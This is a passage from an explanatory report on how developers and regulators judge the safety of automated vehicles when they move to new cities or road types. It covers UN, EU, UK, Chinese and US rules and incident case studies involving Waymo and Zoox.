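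The last column shows the effect of test-time adaptation, in which the model adjusts itself while driving. It changes fewer than 8,000 of its 86 million parameters to make detections more confident and planned paths closer to where the car then went. Any change that makes this match worse is rejected. The method needs no labelled data from Singapore, but the model on the road is no longer exactly the one that engineers tested. The evidence in the safety case therefore has to cover every change the updating procedure might make.

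Another method uses simulation to prepare the model for a new city before it drives there. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, started with a model that had learned from human driving in Boston. They built a simulation of Singapore from its lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and filled it with copies of the model that learned by driving among one another. The copies gained points for reaching their destination and lost them for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty kept them close to the human driving style learned in Boston. The share of simulated trips that reached their destination rose from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent.

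That is a large improvement without any recordings of local driving. It is still far from evidence of safety, because the trips last nine seconds, the model receives the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, and a trip that reaches its destination may still have included a collision. Wang and colleagues add that Wayve, a British developer, has shown that large models can drive in new cities without local data if those cities resemble the training data. They say that distinctly different traffic still requires local demonstrations.

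Both methods change the software as well as the city, so the developer needs two "no worse" beliefs, that the new city is no harder for the old model and that the adapted model drives there at least as well as the old one would. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident in each, the confidence that both are true may be as low as 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the vehicle in Zhao and colleagues' example needed about 170 million clean miles in the second city, even after 69 million in the first.

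## Who approves a move to a new area, and how have such moves gone?

Several bodies often share the decision on whether an automated vehicle may drive in a new city. In the EU, one authority approves the type of vehicle, and member states keep control over where and how it operates. In the United States, developers certify their own vehicles, states issue permits, and the federal regulator mostly steps in after something has gone wrong.

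### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving with largely the same content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a different treaty, which also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. The UN's objection period for Regulation No. 185 runs until the end of January 2027. GTR 26 has no effect in a country until that country writes it into law. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

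Neither text sets a pass mark for safe driving. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both rely less on strict tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service. Sidley describes what the draft of GTR 26 asked of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company;
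- a safety case for a described ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, light and traffic;
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with proof that the simulation is credible;
- monitoring after deployment, with reports to the authorities and a duty to revise the hazard analysis in the light of what happens;
- a recorder for safety-related driving data.

Requirements on the driving itself are qualitative. For example, the ADS must not cause a collision and must try to make an unavoidable one less severe. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if they find the evidence unconvincing.

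The management system belongs to the company, so much of an audit of it remains useful when the company enters another city. But the safety case depends on the ODD and has to change with it. Monitoring matters most just after a move, when the developer has the least local evidence.

Crashes are too rare to give a quick warning, so the European Commission has proposed indicators such as near misses and short following distances. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one set of data on American drivers included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In that data, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, and time to collision scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these drivers were human, and an ADS may keep a safe distance until it fails to detect something.

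According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a paper before the UN working party, regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road, and the manufacturer must validate and assess each retrained version as a new one. That would rule out the test-time adaptation that Fang and colleagues tried in Singapore, in which the model adjusts itself as it drives. Japan has also proposed studying whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to find out why one of them crashed.

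### A new area inside the old ODD

The working party has also drafted guidance on how to apply both texts, including in new areas. In the version GlobalAutoRegs summarised in August 2026, a manufacturer that enters an area within its existing ODD might not need to modify the ODD, provided it has considered the conditions there. But it must amend the safety case if traffic laws or traffic behaviour there differ from those the ADS has been shown to comply with.

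This wording isn't final. The passage was in square brackets, which mark unsettled text in UN drafts, and the August proposal was to remove them. The guidance will not be binding even if the forum adopts it in March 2027. According to a proposed introduction, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance adds no requirements, and each safety case must suit its own system and ODD.

The distinction between the ODD and the safety case is useful because two cities can fit the same ODD and still differ in how people drive. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, made this point in an April amendment, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The amendment added "traffic behaviour" to the sentence on traffic laws because an ODD doesn't define how road users behave. WMG also wanted the passage to mention new traffic densities and new types of road user.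 That wording would treat the city with a pedestrian at a crossing every 200 metres as different from the one with a pedestrian every 5 kilometres. The August summary is vaguer, referring only to "conditions and environment".

Neither version specifies how different behaviour has to be, and the manufacturer, who would rather not redo the work, makes the first judgement. The risk budget could make that judgement less open to interpretation. The limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³ failures per encounter assumes that a pedestrian steps out every 1,000 kilometres. If it happens every 400 kilometres in the new city, the same budget allows only 6 × 10⁻⁴. A developer could therefore measure exposure in the new area before launch and reopen the safety case wherever exposure is higher than the figure used for the old area.

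### Europe, Britain and China

EU type approval does not determine where a vehicle may operate. The regulation on fully automated vehicles (text on EUR-Lex) lets member states regulate these vehicles' circulation in traffic and the safety of their operation in local transport services. A robotaxi approved in one member state may therefore still need consent from a city or national authority in another.

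Under the UN rules, the authority in the receiving country may know little about the safety case. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to receiving countries, the British representative said it applied only to countries that grant approvals. This arrangement is normal for brakes or headlamps, which work the same way everywhere, but it is harder to defend for a pedestrian predictor whose evidence comes from another country's streets.

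Britain's draft safety principles, published in June 2026 under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, address this weakness more directly. The Act requires a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and the draft says any comparison with human drivers must be representative of comparable places. A developer couldn't use San Francisco's human injury rate to justify a service in Phoenix, where the rate is less than a third as high. In Britain, it would have to explain why its figures for human drivers suit Milton Keynes and not only London.

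China has adopted a compulsory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for level 3 and level 4 systems in cars, buses and trucks. It published the standard on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Chinese representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more specific provisions.

One of these requirements covers what the ADS does when it can't continue. If the driver fails to take over from a level 3 system, the system must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This requirement applies in any Chinese city, whatever the local crash rate.

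### The American position

The United States has no federal standard for how an ADS drives. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with the UN's reliance on a safety case. NHTSA, the safety agency, wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that manufacturers should be able to know for certain whether a vehicle passes. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term.

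The work is at an early stage. The Office of Management and Budget's federal agenda scheduled an advance notice, which only invites comments, for October 2026. In July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to collect data for the standard, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). In June it had withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for developers and operators of automated vehicles (Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA's voluntary guidance, unchanged since 2017, is due for an update that may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions. Comments on the topics close in July 2027.

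Fixed tests and safety cases have opposite weaknesses when a vehicle moves to a new area. If a vehicle passes a fixed test, such as one for stopping at red lights, the pass counts in every city, and no developer can argue that the requirement should not apply. But the test does not measure how often the vehicle will meet a given situation, and a learned component may do well in the test and still handle an unusual junction badly. A safety case can take account of local conditions, though its quality depends on the developer's openness and the assessor's skill. The two would work best together, with tests as a minimum and a safety case for the rest, much as the EU already combines them.

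For now, states decide most of what a developer may do in a new area. Hunton notes that California, for example, requires several permits, while some other states require less.

The closest federal equivalent to staged approval is an exemption for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has no conventional controls and doesn't meet parts of eight standards. The exemption lasts two years from 31 July 2026 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA (2026) will issue "Operational Authorizations" that may expand as the technology matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and the agency can change the conditions or withdraw the exemption, according to Carrier Management (2026). This arrangement resembles Burton and Herd's advice to start with tight restrictions and relax them as experience accumulates.

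### Two older tests for reuse

Railway engineers and carmakers have long had rules for deciding when a good record counts for a new use. EU railway law, in Regulation 402/2013, lets a company judge a hazard acceptable by comparison with a "reference system" if that system meets four conditions:

1. It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces.
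3. It works under similar operational conditions.
4. It works under similar environmental conditions.

Where the new system differs, the company has to show by other means that it is at least as safe. It also compares the systems one hazard at a time, which suits automated driving because a developer does not have to accept or reject its whole earlier record. In the crossing example, the developer could use its first city as the reference for pedestrians in daylight and, if that city had no unlit crossings, start afresh for those.

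The condition on similar functions is too weak for learned components. A retrained detector has the same function and interfaces as its predecessor, taking in camera images and outputting bounding boxes, but it may miss people that its predecessor detected. The developer would need a further condition, such as replaying the same recordings through both versions.

ISO 26262 has a stricter test called "proven in use". A manufacturer can reuse an existing part with less new safety work if the part and its conditions of use are the same or nearly so, and if field data show hardly any dangerous incidents. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D. For the most demanding grade, the rate of incidents must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 70 per cent confidence. With no incidents at all, this takes

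−ln(0.3) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ hours.

A million private cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would reach that total in three years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each operating ten hours a day, would need 110 years. Even grade A, which requires a hundredth of the hours, would take the fleet about 13 months, and few software releases of a learned driving system stay in use that long. The manufacturer must also analyse every change to the part or its surroundings to determine whether the credit still applies.

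Another obstacle, besides the numbers, is that ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a detector could pass this test and still miss many pedestrians. As they stand, neither test lets a developer of learned components rely much on an old record, but both require the developer to compare functions, operation and surroundings explicitly before citing one.

### How developers decide for themselves

Since regulators set few numerical targets, much depends on the developer's own approval process. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues, sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a software release. The targets for these criteria depend on the deployment context, and Waymo doesn't publish them. An approval can limit the ODD, the miles the fleet may drive and how those miles are split between cities.

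The limit on how miles are split between cities makes sense because a fleet's expected harm depends on where it drives. Suppose a release is likely to have 0.5 serious events per million miles in one city and 2.0 in another, and the developer's limit for the fleet is 1.0. The release passes with a fifth of its miles in the harder city, where the fleet average is 0.8, but fails with half its miles there, because the average rises to 1.25. The developer could approve the release on condition that at most a third of the miles are in the harder city.

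That condition keeps the fleet within its limit but allows people in the harder city to face twice the intended risk. A separate limit for each city would prevent this. Because Waymo keeps its targets private, outsiders can't tell whether it sets a limit for each city, or whether it loosened a target when it entered a new place.

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, publishes the structure of its safety case. The top-level claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The supporting claims are that the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Aurora began driverless daytime runs between Dallas and Houston in good weather in spring 2025 and added night driving that summer.

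Such a structure helps a developer see which claims a move affects. The claim about the company needs little change for a new motorway route. The claim about normal driving needs new evidence if the route has steeper hills or more dust, and the claim about failures needs new evidence if there are fewer places to pull over. But a published framework only lists the claims a developer intends to support, without showing how well it has supported them. Waymo has published more about its methods and crash record, and Aurora has made the structure of its argument easier to inspect, but neither has given outsiders enough information to check a decision to expand.

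### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo's overall crash record is good, so the clearest lessons about expansion come from failures that barely affect its crash rate. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations by Waymo vehicles from May 2025 to January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that bus cameras in Austin recorded 23 in the school year up to late January.

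After its robotaxis passed stopped school buses, Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Austin's school district counted five violations in November after updates meant to solve the problem. It asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children arrive and leave, and Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency found that most of the incidents had happened after the date of the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

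The law on school buses was much the same in Waymo's earlier cities, so a rule that reopens the safety case only for different traffic laws or behaviour might not have helped. Waymo seems to have assumed that its vehicles' ability to obey a familiar law would carry over to cities where it came up in new forms or more often. School bus encounters are an obvious category to test separately, so the gap was more likely in the acceptance criterion. Waymo reported no collisions in the Austin incidents, so a limit on illegal passes per loading bus would have flagged them but a limit on crashes would not.

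In its defence, Waymo says its vehicles handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. That may be true. When a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped bus in Austin on 12 January, five other vehicles did the same. But ordinary drivers are too lenient a standard here, because a careful driver doesn't pass a bus with its stop arms out. The public figures also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they cover encounters across the country but only those violations caught on camera in two school districts.

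Three school weeks would have been enough to test the fix locally. Austin had recorded a little over one violation a week that autumn, so if the update had changed nothing, the chance of three weeks without a violation was less than 5 per cent. Five violations in November gave the district good reason to doubt the fix before the formal recall.

The incident on 12 January also showed that the vehicle's safety depends partly on remote assistants. The vehicle had stopped correctly and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the vehicle drove on, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Requesting help is sensible when the system has low confidence, but the assistant may then make the error instead. If assistants are wrong in one of every 100 such cases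 and the vehicle always follows their advice, better perception can't bring the failure rate in those cases below 1 per cent. The safety case for a new city therefore also needs evidence about the assistants, including how well they can see the bus.

### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a child who ran into the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo reported that the vehicle braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

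The comparison supports the claim that the vehicle reacts quickly, but it doesn't establish that the vehicle was driving at the right speed beforehand. Under constant braking, the square of a vehicle's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Here that drop was 17² − 6² = 253, so a vehicle travelling at about 16 miles per hour (√253) would have stopped just in time, even ignoring the shorter distance it would have covered before the brakes acted. NHTSA is examining how the vehicle is meant to behave near schools at drop-off times.

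Comparing the vehicle with a reference driver who enters the scene at the same speed can't show whether the vehicle should already have slowed down. A careful parent who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car might already have slowed to 12. The missing criterion concerns caution before a conflict begins. It needs to take account of the hour as much as the street, because conditions in a school zone at eight in the morning differ from those at midnight.

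### From city streets to freeways

Waymo expanded to a new type of road in 2025 when it moved onto freeways, in some cases in cities where it already operated. On 11 April 2026 an incident on a freeway led the company to review how its vehicles handle closures. Five similar events followed in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, according to Jacobs in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*.

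Waymo restricted some freeway driving after the April events, but the restrictions evidently weren't enough to prevent more in May. It then suspended freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and in June approved a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Some of these vehicles had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

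When Waymo suspended the service, it said its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026)). That is about 380,000 times between 11 April and 18 May. With 13 known events in that period, the failure rate would be about one in 29,000 encounters. But if only one in 1,000 of those zones was a closed freeway lane or ramp, the vehicles would have failed in 13 of 380 such encounters, or one in 29. Waymo hasn't published the actual share, so this calculation only illustrates how far the overall failure rate could understate the rate at closed freeway lanes and ramps.

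Roadworks on freeways can be harder to handle than either city roadworks or open freeways would suggest, just as rain and darkness can be harder in combination. The system was presumably expected to handle freeway roadworks because it could handle the other two. According to Waymo's recall report, one cause was that the system prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. A vehicle may have good reason not to brake or swerve sharply at freeway speed, but that reason is much weaker on a city street.

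The missing slice was therefore a combination of two attributes. The events also came in clusters, with five on one day and seven on another. Vehicles that share software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a developer should count seven failures there as strong evidence of one weakness, not as seven independent trials. Similarly, a thousand clean passes through the same set of cones are much weaker evidence than clean passes through a thousand different roadworks.

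Flooding exposed a related problem in the same month, when Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, shortly after a recall over vehicles driving onto flooded roads. Rain within the ODD can leave deep water on some streets but not others. A developer that divides the ODD by rainfall intensity, with no attribute for standing water, will not find this weakness until it enters a place where streets often flood.

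### Emergency scenes

In early July 2026, Morrison warned developers about a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency responders and asked them to fix it. He told Bloomberg that responders don't bring extra people to drive a vehicle away. NHTSA would use its enforcement powers if the problem continued, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

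In this case developers appear to have carried over a fallback, the usual safe response of stopping when an ADS is unsure. On most streets this harms nobody, but in front of a fire station or beside a burning house, a stationary vehicle can delay help for people who have no connection to it. Crash benchmarks don't count that delay, so a developer would need a separate criterion, such as the minutes its vehicles obstruct responders per 1,000 emergency scenes. The Chinese requirement to avoid blocking traffic would help, but a vehicle that pulls over can still occupy the roadside space a fire engine needs.

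The warning concerned several companies. In June, a Zoox robotaxi had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas because it could not detect the heavy smoke ahead. Quartz (2026) reports that after the warning, Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles and improved the software's response to smoke.

The British taxonomy BSI PAS 1883 lists smoke alongside fog and dust, but Zoox's tests evidently did not cover heavy smoke well enough. Engineers may have expected methods developed for fog to work for smoke too, though smoke can be denser, can begin at a sharp edge and usually means that people and hoses are nearby.

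The federal exemption followed within weeks. In granting it, NHTSA judged the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets the waived standards, which cover items such as wipers, lamps, glazing and brakes. That judgement doesn't cover how well the ADS drives, which the agency will assess through its Operational Authorizations. A fleet that grows from 105 towards several thousand will meet far more fires, floods and closed roads, so it will fail more often even if its failure rate per encounter stays the same. At 20 times the mileage, an event that happened once in five years would happen every three months.
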